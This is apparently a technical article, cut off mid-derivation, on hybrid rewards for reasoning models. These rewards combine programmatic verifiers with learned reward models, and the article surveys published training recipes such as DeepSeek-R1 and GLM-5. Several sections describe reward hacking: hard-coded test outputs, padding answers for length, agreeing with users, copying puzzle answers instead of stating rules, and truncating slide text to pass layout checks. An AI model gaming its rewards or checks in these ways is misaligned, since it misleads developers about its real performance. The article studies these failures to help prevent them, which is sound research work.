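# Hybrid rewards for reasoning models: combining a programmatic correctness check with a learned style or process reward

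## Verifiers, learned rewards and the reasons for combining them

A hybrid reward combines a fixed program's check of a language model's answer with a score from a second, trained model. Developers use it in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which the language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to write the kinds of response that earned high rewards.

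Rewards for language models have come from two main sources. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats them as separate kinds of post-training, which is training done after a model's initial training on text. In preference fine-tuning, a trained reward model substitutes for human judgements of style and helpfulness. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks answers in domains such as mathematics and code. Checkable rewards are central to reasoning models, which write out long intermediate work before they answer. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, names OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 as examples. A hybrid reward combines the reward model's score and the result of the program's check into one number.

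### One response and its scores

Suppose the prompt is: "A jar holds 64 marbles, of which 16 are red. What is the probability of drawing a red marble? Answer with a fraction in lowest terms." The reference answer is 1/4, and the policy responds in three steps:

1. There are 16 red marbles out of 64, so the probability is 16/64.
2. The digit 6 appears above and below the line, so strike it out. This leaves 1/4.
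3. The answer is 1/4.

The second step is nonsense. Striking out digits happens to work for 16/64, but the same move turns 12/24 into 1/4.

A verifier is a program that accepts or rejects an answer by a fixed rule, such as an answer match, a unit test or a proof checker. The typical mathematics verifier described in *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) parses the final answer, simplifies it and compares it with the reference. It returns 1 for the marble response. This is an outcome reward, a single score for the whole response, and here it depends only on the last line.

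A reward model reads the prompt and the whole response and returns a single real number, say 2.3. (The learned scores in this example are illustrative.) On its own that number means little. Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair marked as better, and they minimise the Bradley–Terry loss:

L = −E[ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ]

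In this formula x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred response, y⁻ the rejected one and r the model's score. E is the average over training pairs, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Minimising the loss pushes the preferred response's score above the rejected one's. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. As Liu, Xu and colleagues point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), only the difference between the scores matters. Adding 100 to every score would leave the loss unchanged. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and the loss doesn't cap them, which makes them awkward to add to a verifier's 0 or 1.

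The score measures different things depending on who or what labelled the pairs. If people preferred clear and confident prose, the marble response may score fairly well. Developers can also build the pairs from answer correctness, preferring a right answer to a wrong one, and such pairs never penalise the struck-out digit. The same is true of what Lambert calls an outcome reward model, which learns from right-or-wrong labels to predict the probability that the final answer is correct.

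A process reward model (PRM) scores each intermediate step, for example 0.98, 0.07 and 0.60. In the common setup that Lambert describes, the training data label each step as correct, neutral or incorrect, and the model learns to predict the label from the problem and the steps so far. The designer must then choose how to combine the step scores into one. Here the mean is 0.55 and the minimum is 0.07, so the choice determines whether one bad step is enough to give the whole response a low score. A plain sum would also reward the addition of extra steps.

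Not every PRM would catch the error, however. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) separates models that learn whether a step is correct from models that learn whether a step tends to lead to a right final answer. The second kind is attractive because its labels need no human annotators. A language model completes the solution many times from a given step, and a program counts how many completions reach the right answer. But the marble solution already contains 1/4 after step 2, so nearly every completion would end in the right answer, and the worst line in the response would get a label close to 1.

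A judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade responses, often by writing a critique before the verdict. It may work from a rubric, a written list of criteria that it marks one by one. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a single call to the judge returns a 0 or 1 for every criterion. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. The standard reward, set out in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), is the weighted sum of the marks divided by the total of the positive weights, with the result kept between 0 and 1. For example, the marble rubric might give 4 points for the right answer, 4 for valid steps, 1 for stating the total number of marbles and 1 for plain wording. The response fails only on valid steps, so it still gets 6 points out of 10. This compensation between criteria lets a policy make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easy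 ones.

Reward models, PRMs, judges and learned verifiers (models trained to decide whether an answer is correct) are all learned rewards, because a trained model produces the score. The literature uses the word "verifier" loosely. Liu and colleagues note that people often call reward models "verifier models", and Bista describes symbolic, learned and hybrid verifiers. Distinguishing rule-based verifiers from learned ones is useful for studying reward hacking, because a fixed rule and a trained network fail in different ways.

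### How scores become updates

None of these numbers changes the policy until an algorithm converts them into updates. A widely used algorithm for mathematical reasoning is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs an extra model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. The advantage of response i, which sets the direction and size of its update, is:

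Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Rᵢ is the reward of that response, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO also penalises the policy for drifting far from a reference model.

In a group of four responses, two right and two wrong, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the mean is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. This standard deviation is calculated by dividing by the number of responses, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Dividing by one fewer gives advantages of ±0.87, and *OR Else* (2026) counts this convention among the things that affect the estimate. If only one of the four responses is right, dividing by four gives it an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58,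 so a rare success gets a larger advantage than a common one.

The outcome version of GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If the marble response is one of the two correct ones, the step that strikes out the sixes gets the same +1 as the step that sets up the fraction.

The formula works with any source of reward. *DeepSeekMath* used scores from a reward model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the version that uses a verifier, where R is 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise.

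### True reward and proxy reward

The true reward is what the designer wants, such as correct answers with sound and readable reasoning. Nobody can compute it for every response, so training optimises a measurable stand-in, called a proxy reward. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the proxy reward while the true reward stalls or falls. *RubricArmor* (2026), following Skalse and colleagues (2022), uses a stricter definition that requires the true reward to fall. The wider definition seems more useful, since rising scores can mislead a developer even when the true reward only stalls.

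A verifier can be easy to hack. If a coding task rewards the share of unit tests passed, and those tests call a sorting function on three lists, a program that just stores the three expected outputs in a table earns full reward without sorting anything. Bista warns that incomplete tests leave this kind of reward open to gaming, and Liu and colleagues include cheating on known test cases among the behaviours that researchers have reported.

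Length is the plainest example of how a policy can exploit a learned reward. If the longer response won most of the comparisons in the training data, the reward model may score length itself, and the policy can then gain reward by padding its responses. Liu and colleagues cite experiments by Singhal and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback did this. They also describe policies that agree with a view the user has expressed instead of stating the facts.

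A developer can read the three tests and add a fourth. A learned reward model's preference for length is harder to inspect because it is spread across the network's weights, and the developer may discover it only when the policy starts writing longer answers.

### Why developers add a learned score

A developer with a working verifier therefore needs a good reason to add a learned score. The most mechanical reason follows from the GRPO formula. If all four responses are right, every reward equals the mean of 1, so every advantage is 0. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The advantages are also 0 if all four are wrong. In both cases, the model learns nothing from the verifier, and the computation used for sampling is wasted.

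How often this happens depends on the prompt's difficulty. If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, and the G responses in a group are independent, the group is uniform (all correct or all wrong) with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. With groups of eight, that probability is under 1% for a prompt the policy solves half the time, 43% for one it solves nine times in ten, and 85% for one it solves one time in fifty. Larger groups are uniform less often but take more compute. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question, and at that size the last two figures drop to about 0.1% and 27%, though a prompt the policy never solves still always produces a uniform group.

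A learned score can break the tie, because two responses rarely receive exactly the same real number. Tao and colleagues make this a central argument for hybrid rewards, since training with a verifier alone, they argue, leans toward easier, strictly checkable cases and underuses the hardest and most informative prompts. The argument is convincing about the missing signal but leaves open whether the learned score is a good replacement. When every answer in a group is wrong, the learned score alone determines which wrong answer training reinforces, and the verifier cannot check that ranking.

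Verifiers also reject correct answers written in an unusual form. A policy that writes "one in four" or "25%" has solved the marble problem, but a strict string match returns 0. Algebraic simplification handles many of these cases but not all, and it misses a list with items in a different order from the reference. Tao and colleagues found that one common checker accepted only about a tenth of the correct answers to hard-to-verify mathematics problems.

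These false negatives can penalise correct answers as well as deny them reward. Suppose two of four responses are right and the verifier accepts only one. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the rejected right answer receives an advantage of −0.58, the same as the wrong ones. Training then pushes the policy away from correct work because of its formatting. A learned score that credits equivalent answers could reduce this penalty. It can also cover tasks with no reference answer, where, as Liu and colleagues note, a verifier has nothing to compare against.

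Even a perfect answer check does not assess the text before the answer. The marble response earns full marks despite an invalid step, and Pan and colleagues argue for process rewards because incorrect reasoning can reach a correct answer. The check also cannot locate an error. In Bista's example, a 200-token solution ends in a wrong answer, and a final reward of 0 does not show which step caused the error. The check does not measure readability either. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by large-scale reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on example responses. The model developed reflection and self-checking, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages.

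A PRM or a judge can grade these things, but Bista warns that if a PRM rewards steps that look plausible, the policy may come to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

### The general form

The simplest way to join the two signals is to add them:

R = V + λS

V is the verifier's result, 1 or 0. S is the learned score, and λ is its weight.

S can be exploited through features of a response that raise the learned score without raising the true reward. A small λ does not reduce this problem in a uniform group, where V is the same for every response. When GRPO subtracts the group mean, V drops out, leaving λ times the differences in S. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which contains the same factor λ, so λ cancels (apart from the effect of the small constant in the denominator). The advantages are therefore those that S alone would have produced, whatever the weight.

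If the total reward is V + λS, where V is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a high learned score S can outweigh a wrong answer. A wrong response outranks a right one whenever its lead in S, multiplied by λ, exceeds 1. With λ at 0.5, a wrong answer with a learned score of 3.1 receives 1.55, while a right answer with a learned score of 0.8 receives 1.40. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls this the additive trap, because the extra rewards are added even when the answer is wrong. Its remedy is gating, which counts the learned reward only when the verifier's result meets a stated condition.

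A developer can also keep S between 0 and 1 and set λ below 1, so that no response the verifier rejects can outscore one it accepts. This limit also affects right answers that the verifier rejected for their form. The learned score may raise such an answer above other rejected responses, but not above an accepted one. Raising λ enough to correct these false negatives could also let wrong answers outscore accepted right ones.

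## Hybrid rewards in published reasoning models

In the sum R = V + λS, the verifier and the learned reward both score the same response. Developers of released models have often separated the two. Some send mathematics prompts to a verifier and chat prompts to a reward model within one training run. Others train on checkable tasks first and add the learned reward later. When both rewards score the same response, the policy can exploit the sum by offsetting a loss on one with a gain on the other. Separating the rewards by prompt or by stage prevents this, but both usually still update the same weights, so a habit that one reward encourages can appear in responses that the other scores.

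*Tulu 3* (2024) is a useful baseline because its reward formula has no learned score. It introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a method that keeps the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback but replaces the reward model with a checking function. This function returns a fixed reward α for a verifiably correct answer and 0 for anything else. The developers applied the method to mathematics and to instructions that a program can check, and they report better results on benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, without losses on other tasks.

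### Both scores on one response

Two months before *Tulu 3*, Alibaba's Qwen team had published a reward that does put both signals on the same response. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, trained a family of mathematics models with GRPO on this reward:

r = σ(0.5 · r_m) + (r_v − 1)

Here r_m is the reward model's score, and r_v is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Since σ keeps the learned part between 0 and 1, a correct answer earns between 0 and 1, and a wrong answer earns between −1 and 0. A wrong answer with a very high learned score of 6 earns −0.05, which is still less than the 0.05 a correct answer earns with a very low score of −6.

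This ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but it doesn't guarantee that every right answer gets a positive advantage. Suppose a group has three right answers with learned scores of 6, 6 and −6, and one wrong answer with a score of 0. The rewards are 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 and −0.50, with a mean of 0.36. The third right answer falls below the mean and receives an advantage of −0.51, so training makes it less likely.

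Yang and colleagues wanted the reward model to give feedback on the quality of reasoning and intermediate steps, beyond the final answer, but they labelled its training responses only by whether the final answer was right. They sampled six responses to each of about 618,000 problems and trained the model to score every right response above every wrong one. The loss never compares two right responses, although the reward formula later uses the model's scores to rank them.

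The ranking of right answers is thus a by-product of learning to separate right from wrong. It may reflect sound reasoning, since sound steps make a right answer more likely, or it may reflect surface features that happen to accompany right answers. Yang and colleagues show that the reward model is good at separating right answers from wrong ones. On the MATH benchmark, their largest model scored 85.9% with a single response, 88.6% with a majority vote over eight responses, and 89.8% when the reward model picked one of the eight. These scores measure only whether the chosen answer is right, so they don't show how well the reward model ranks right answers against each other.

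The team's choice of prompts limited how often the learned score alone determined which responses were reinforced. They kept only the 66,000 problems that earlier models had solved in two to five of eight attempts, and sampled 32 responses to each during training. If a policy solved a problem a quarter of the time, its 32 answers would be all right or all wrong in about one group in 10,000. But success rates rise during training. At a 98% success rate, just over half of all groups would contain only right answers, and only the learned score would distinguish between those answers.

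Plain weighted sums remain in use too. *CogEvol* (2026) describes a system that generates slides and interactive web pages for learning. Its slide reward is 0.6 times a score from a vision–language model (a language model that also reads images) plus 0.4 times a score from a rule engine, both on a scale from 0 to 5. The rule engine measures geometry, such as colliding elements and overflowing tables. CogEvol's developers switched off thinking during this training, so it is included here as a comparison, not as a reasoning model. With these weights, one extra point from the vision–language model makes up for a loss of 1.5 points from the rule engine. For example, a slide that scores 5 from the model and 2 from the rule engine earns 3.8, more than the 3.4 earned by a slide that scores 3 and 4.

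The CogEvol developers re-score every baseline whenever they revise a reward, because each revision changes the reward's scale and old scores can't be compared with new ones. An early bug in their evaluation code sent the model a system template instead of the user's topic, which made the gains from training look larger than they were.

### Different rewards for different prompts

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a different approach, which used rules to check responses where possible and a reward model for the remaining prompts. Math problems with a definite result required the answer in a set format, such as a box, and a compiler and test cases checked the code for programming exercises. For questions with a free-form reference answer, the reward model acted as a learned verifier, deciding whether the response matched the reference. For creative writing, it scored the response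 to the question without a reference.

DeepSeek preferred rules wherever possible because it considered them resistant to manipulation. To make the reward model more reliable, it added the chain of reasoning behind each reward to the training data, along with the reward. DeepSeek says this helps reduce reward hacking on some tasks.

When each prompt is routed to either a correctness check or a learned reward, a pleasant tone cannot compensate for a wrong sum, because tone is not scored on arithmetic prompts. Routing by prompt also solves the problem of incompatible scales, because GRPO normalises rewards within each prompt's group.

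However, that normalisation magnifies small differences in learned score. If four responses to a chat prompt have learned scores of 2.31, 2.31, 2.30 and 2.30, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as for two right and two wrong answers to a mathematics problem. The 0.01 difference may be noise, but it produces a full-sized update. There is no λ here to reduce the learned reward's weight, so its influence depends largely on how many of the prompts go to the reward model.

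The other weakness is that both rewards update the same weights. If the reward model gives higher scores to long, confident prose on chat prompts, that training can affect how the model writes mathematical solutions. The verifier checks only the final answer, so it doesn't penalize padding or false confidence in a solution that ends correctly. Habits learned on checkable tasks can also carry over into conversation.

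*AgentOmnia* (2026) shows that the routing rule must be designed carefully. It trains models to act as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. A router uses the information attached to each attempt to send the attempt to a rule-based check, to rubric scoring or to both. The system then converts every result to 0 or 1. If the rule-based check fails to run, a language-model judge evaluates the attempt instead.

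This fallback prevents a broken checker from giving good work a zero, but it also makes the choice of grader depend partly on the response. In principle, a policy could learn to produce output that crashes the rule-based check and so replace a strict program with a more lenient judge. A developer could watch for this by counting how often the fallback runs during training. Converting rubric scores to 0 or 1 stops tiny differences in score from driving updates, but it also makes ties common again.

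### DeepSeek-R1 and the late preference reward

DeepSeek was more cautious about learned rewards in its first reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) covers two of them. The first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was trained on the equally weighted sum of two rewards computed by programs: an accuracy reward and a format reward for placing the reasoning inside designated tags.

For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek used no neural reward model to score either outcomes or steps, because it had observed that such models are susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning. It also objected that retraining them takes substantial computing power and complicates the training pipeline. The two objections are connected, because a developer may need to retrain a reward model repeatedly as the policy learns to exploit it.

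DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 16 responses to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million scored responses in all. Each response would have been a chance to exploit a flaw in a learned reward model, so the caution is understandable. With program-computed rewards alone, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The readability problems remained, so DeepSeek built DeepSeek-R1 in four stages. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of conversational examples of reasoning, ran reinforcement learning, fine-tuned the model again on about 800,000 examples, and ran reinforcement learning a second time.

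In the first reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek dealt with the mixing of languages by adding a language consistency reward:

Reward_language = (words in the target language) / (all words)

The count covers the chain of thought. This style reward needs no trained model, and its flaws are easy to examine. DeepSeek tested it on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Language consistency declined steadily during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. Mathematics results were about the same with the reward, but coding results were slightly worse.

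A learned score first influenced the model's reasoning through the fine-tuning data. DeepSeek collected about 600,000 reasoning examples by sampling several responses to each prompt and keeping only the correct ones. Where rules could not check an answer, DeepSeek-V3 judged it against the reference. This gives the policy less opportunity to exploit the judge than reinforcement learning would, because the policy imitates a fixed set of accepted responses instead of repeatedly adjusting its output to what the judge accepts. Responses that the judge wrongly accepts still become training examples.

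The second reinforcement learning stage used reward models directly. DeepSeek writes its reward as a sum:

Reward = Reward_reasoning + Reward_general + Reward_language

According to the accompanying description, the first two terms of the formula apply to different data, although the formula appears to add them for a single response. DeepSeek-R1 uses the rule-based reward for reasoning prompts and a reward-model score plus the format reward for general prompts, with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The reward therefore varies by both prompt type and training stage.

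DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses to non-reasoning questions. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the two responses in random order each time, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear average difference. To guard against length bias, it also made the preferred and rejected responses comparable in length across the dataset. During reinforcement learning, the helpfulness model scored only the final summary, not the reasoning before it.

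Even so, DeepSeek used general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps. DeepSeek explains that more steps with the preference reward may lead to reward hacking. In its example, the reward rose as training with the helpfulness model continued, while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell.

This is the most direct sign in these recipes that a reward model for general answers can damage reasoning. The helpfulness model was trained only on non-reasoning questions, yet programming performance fell. The evidence is thin, because DeepSeek presents one run without a control and doesn't give the mix of prompts in its description of the episode. Extended training on general prompts might have weakened the model's programming under any reward. The fall on Codeforces also doesn't show whether answers to general questions became worse,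 although DeepSeek interprets the episode as a departure from real human preferences.

The released model stopped short of this problem. The table below compares it with the checkpoint from just before the second reinforcement learning stage.

| Benchmark | How it is graded | Before the second stage | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Language-model judge | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | Language-model judge | 75.6 | 92.3 |
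| IFEval | Program | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 | Answer match | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | Test cases | 64.6 | 65.9 |

The gains were by far the largest on the two benchmarks judged by a language model. DeepSeek had used the prompt format of one of them, ArenaHard, to produce the preference labels for its helpfulness model, so ArenaHard resembles the training reward unusually closely. Some of the improvement may be specific to language-model judges. The smaller gain on IFEval, which uses programs to check whether a response follows instructions, suggests that at least part of the improvement was more general.

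Limiting the number of training steps is a crude safeguard. It gives the policy less opportunity to exploit flaws in the reward model but does not fix them, and a safe number of steps for one reward model may be too many for another. DeepSeek acknowledges that it had no reliable reward for tasks such as writing, so it relied on human-annotated supervised data for them and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps.

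### Separate stages and specialists in 2026

Developers of more recent models use learned rewards more freely and have added a way to restore abilities learned in one training stage and weakened by another. *GLM-5* (2026) describes three successive stages of reinforcement learning. The first covers mathematics, science, code and reasoning with tools. The second trains the model to act as an agent in software and search tasks, and the third covers general conversation and writing.

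The reasoning stage uses binary outcome rewards from either "judge models or evaluation systems", depending on the domain and the source of the problem. A reward of 0 or 1 may therefore come from a judge model rather than a programmatic check.

GLM-5's general stage combines rule-based functions, outcome reward models and generative reward models (judges). According to its developers, outcome reward models give steady scores and train efficiently, but the policy can more easily exploit superficial patterns in them. They say generative reward models resist this better, but give more variable scores. The developers argue that blending all three balances these weaknesses, though they give no weights and no comparison with simpler rewards. They also add responses by human experts as examples of style, because optimising on model-written text alone tended to produce verbose and formulaic answers.

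Training in stages gives the last reward an advantage. Once the general stage begins, updates for conversation can erode skills from the reasoning stage. GLM-5's developers counter this with a final round of distillation, in which the model learns to imitate earlier checkpoints of itself. These checkpoints serve as teachers, each on prompts from its own training set. The current model writes a response, and each token receives this advantage:

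A = log( p_teacher / p_model )

The two terms are the probabilities that the teacher and the current model assign to that token. If the teacher assigns a probability of 0.6 and the model assigns 0.2, the advantage is +1.10, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher instead assigns 0.1, the advantage is −0.69. The method uses no reward model or verifier. It can restore a lost skill, but it would also copy any undesirable behavior that a teacher had learned from a flawed reward.

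The clearest reward hacking that *GLM-5* reports involved a rule-based reward for style. To train slide generation, the developers rendered each slide and measured properties such as the width and height of its elements. The policy learned to cut off text that was too long and to manipulate spacing, which satisfied the measurements without improving the layout. The developers then changed the renderer to prevent this. After the full slide training, which also included fine-tuning on selected examples, the share of pages with the required 16:9 shape rose from 40% to 92%. Human evaluators preferred GLM-5 to its predecessor GLM-4.5 with an overall win rate of 67.5%, but this compares two whole models and doesn't isolate the effect of the repaired reward.

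*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) separates the rewards further still, by training separate models. DeepSeek fine-tunes a specialist for each domain and then trains it by reinforcement learning with rewards for that domain. It then combines more than ten of these specialists into one model through distillation, which replaces the mixed reinforcement learning stage of its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. The final model minimises:

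L = Σᵢ wᵢ · D_KL( π ‖ π_Eᵢ )

In this formula, π is the final model, π_Eᵢ is specialist i, and wᵢ is its weight. D_KL measures how much the final model's token probabilities differ from the specialist's on responses generated by the final model.

During reinforcement learning, training one specialist on a learned reward cannot affect the mathematics specialist, because the two have separate weights. Behaviors learned from that reward could still affect the final model's mathematics through distillation, which trains a single set of weights to imitate all the teachers. DeepSeek credits this method with largely avoiding the performance loss that often accompanies mixed reinforcement learning, but its description of the method includes no direct comparison.

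DeepSeek also changed its learned reward. Rules and test cases still handle tasks that are easy to verify. For tasks that are harder to verify, it replaced conventional reward models, which output a single number, with the policy itself, which grades responses using rubrics. Reinforcement learning trains the policy's writing and grading together, so both improve. DeepSeek says that this yields highly robust scores and needs only a small set of human annotations.

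The approach addresses DeepSeek's earlier objection to the resources needed to retrain neural rewards for R1, because the judge now improves along with the policy. But a policy that doesn't recognise a kind of error is likely to miss it when grading too. And because the judge keeps changing, a rise in average reward could mean better responses or more lenient grading. Scoring a fixed set of old responses at intervals would help to distinguish the two, but DeepSeek's description of the judge doesn't include such a test.

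DeepSeek trained a later release, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), with the same sequence of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation, and introduced no new training algorithm. In the September 2026 report, DeepSeek attributes essentially all of the improvement to larger, more varied and more verifiable collections of synthetic tasks and environments. If that is right, developers may gain more from widening the range of tasks they can check than from refining the learned reward for tasks they can't.

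### What developers disclose

The recipes that use both kinds of reward compare as follows.

| Model and date of report | Verifier part | Learned part | Where they meet | Reported hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, September 2024 | Answer match | Reward model trained on answer correctness | Same response | None in the account of its training |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | Answer rules, compiler and tests | Reward model for free-form answers and writing | Different prompts | Names the risk and a countermeasure |
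| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Answer rules, tests, format and language share | Helpfulness and safety models | Different prompts, in the last 400 steps | Helpfulness reward rose as Codeforces performance fell |
| GLM-5, February 2026 | Rules, tests and slide measurements | Judges, outcome reward models and generative reward models | Different stages, then a blend in the general stage | Cut-off text and manipulated spacing in slides |
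| DeepSeek-V4, June 2026 | Rules and tests | The policy as a judge with rubrics | Different tasks and specialists, merged by distillation | None in the account of its reward |

The last column doesn't reliably show which arrangement is safest, because developers find reward hacking only when they check a measure that the reward doesn't include. DeepSeek noticed the problem in R1 because it tracked programming performance alongside the helpfulness reward. If a report mentions no hacking, the reward may be sound, or the developer may not have run such a check.

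OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not generally publish the reward formulas for their leading reasoning models, the balance between programmatic checks and learned judges, or the number of training steps under each. They also do not routinely release training curves that would let outsiders compare a learned reward with an independent measure of performance. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which of these arrangements, if any, those models use. The public evidence on hybrid rewards in large models comes mostly from developers that release their models' weights.

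## Why a learned term reopens the reward-hacking problem

Policies hack verifiers too, so the correctness check is rarely a perfect signal even before a developer adds a learned score. But the two parts of a hybrid reward fail in different ways, which affects how far a policy can exploit an error once it finds one.

### How policies exploit imperfect verifiers

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tests models on puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains, gives their directions, and asks for a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The verifier applies the rule to the same trains and checks the directions. A model can pass by just copying the directions from the puzzle, writing that train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west and so on.

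To catch this, the researchers renamed the trains and cars, changed nothing else, and tested the same output again. A real rule still works under the new names, but a list fails because names like "train 0" no longer exist. Models from the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3 produced such lists, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral produced none. GPT-5-mini produced 0 at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some lists were disguised as rules that named particular cars.

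Comparing model families is weak evidence about the cause, since they differ in much more than their rewards. Helff and colleagues ran a more convincing, controlled experiment in which they trained two copies of the same base model and changed only the verifier. With the original verifier, a gap opened between the reward and the score on puzzles with renamed objects, and kept widening. With a verifier that renamed the objects first, the gap stayed near zero. All of these results come from one family of logic puzzles.

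Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this kind of training makes a policy worse. Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a right answer, the share of correct responses is p(1 − q). Verifier reward can then rise while correctness falls if, at some moment in training,

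p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

The left side is the correctness lost as a larger share of accepted responses are wrong. The right side is the correctness gained as the verifier accepts more responses. Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of responses and 30% of those are wrong, so 42% of all responses are correct. If acceptance rises to 64% and the wrong share rises to 36%, correctness falls to 41%. If the wrong share rises only to 32%, correctness rises to 43.5%.

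Two effects change q. First, wrong answers that pass the check earn full reward, so the more of them there are, the more they contribute to each update. Second, a change that makes correct answers more likely than rejected ones may make wrong answers that pass even more likely, or it may limit them.

The share of accepted responses that are wrong at the start of training therefore matters. In a simplified simulation, correctness rose throughout when this share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell from the beginning when it was 50%. Moya and colleagues also trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace digits in a sequence, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of test responses, but only 2.2% were correct. The experiment shows how far training can amplify a hack, but it doesn't measure how often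 policies discover one, because the researchers had already taught the model the shortcut and put a hint in each prompt that made it easy to use.

Their analysis also implies that a developer cannot find wrongly accepted responses by monitoring only the prompts, responses and verifier results, because that record would be identical whether the accepted responses were right or wrong. The developer needs separate checks of correctness, such as audits.

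False positives can spread more easily when many problems share the same wrong answer. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, with a verifier that accepted the right answer and one designated wrong answer to each. They kept the number of false positives constant and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. Afterwards, the figure was 2.5% when every problem had its own wrong answer and 16% when all 64 shared one. The 16% figure varied widely between runs, but with sampled GRPO the shared wrong answer clearly became dominant, and the proportion of accepted answers that were wrong rose by 66 percentage points.

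This happens because all the problems update the same weights. Each problem that accepts "00" makes it more likely on every problem, and each rejection has the opposite effect. The dependence on sharing disappeared when every problem had its own copy of the model.

Li and colleagues' result suggests why a learned reward could be risky, although they did not test one. A learned reward uses a single network to score answers to every prompt. If that network favours long answers, it probably does so on most prompts, so few prompts push the policy back toward shorter ones. A verifier's mistake can be just as widespread, as when a parser accepts a malformed answer to any question, but it can also be limited to a single weak test.

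### A program's error and a learned score's error

A verifier's false positives stay the same until someone edits its code. In the train puzzles, they include every list with the right directions, a fault that a developer who knows about it can describe in one sentence. A reward model has no comparable set of mistakes, because its score for every possible text differs, by a little or a lot, from the score the designer would have given.

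A policy also has far more ways to influence the learned score S, because any word of the response can change it, while an answer-matching verifier's result depends only on the final answer.

Developers can look for a verifier's faults before training begins. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing, which means running the verifier on many generated inputs to expose defects, such as accepting printed output as evidence that code is correct. Developers can probe a reward model similarly, by scoring padded or repetitive responses. But they learn little about the model's other faults from one bad score, because they can't trace that score to a line of code.

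The errors of a learned score also tend to grow during training. Liu and colleagues conclude that many reward models, especially those that output a single number, become less reliable when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning differs from their training data. Reinforcement learning creates such a difference because the policy's responses drift away from the reward model's training data as the policy searches for higher scores. A verifier that compares fractions, however, works equally well throughout training unless the policy changes how it formats answers.

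Repairing a verifier also differs from repairing a learned reward model. Helff and colleagues closed the gap in their verifier by renaming objects, which left real rules unaffected. A developer who catches a policy padding its answers can add training pairs in which the shorter response wins and retrain the reward model, but retraining can also change the scores of responses where length was not the problem. This may reduce the old weakness while introducing a new one, so the developer has to search again.

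Patching a verifier still takes judgement about which false positives to remove. Li and colleagues compared two patches that removed the same number of false positives, one aimed at a wrong answer shared by every problem and the other at scattered wrong answers. The first patch left the model 8 percentage points more accurate than the second did at one learning rate, and 38 points more accurate at another. The verifier's reward was high in every case, so it could not be used to tell which patch was better.

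### Optimisation among accepted answers

The main problem with a hybrid reward arises after the policy has learned to pass the verifier. Every accepted answer has V = 1, so S alone determines which of them gets a higher reward.

A standard result makes this precise. Suppose training maximises a reward R minus a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from a reference model. The ideal solution is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( R(x, y) / β )

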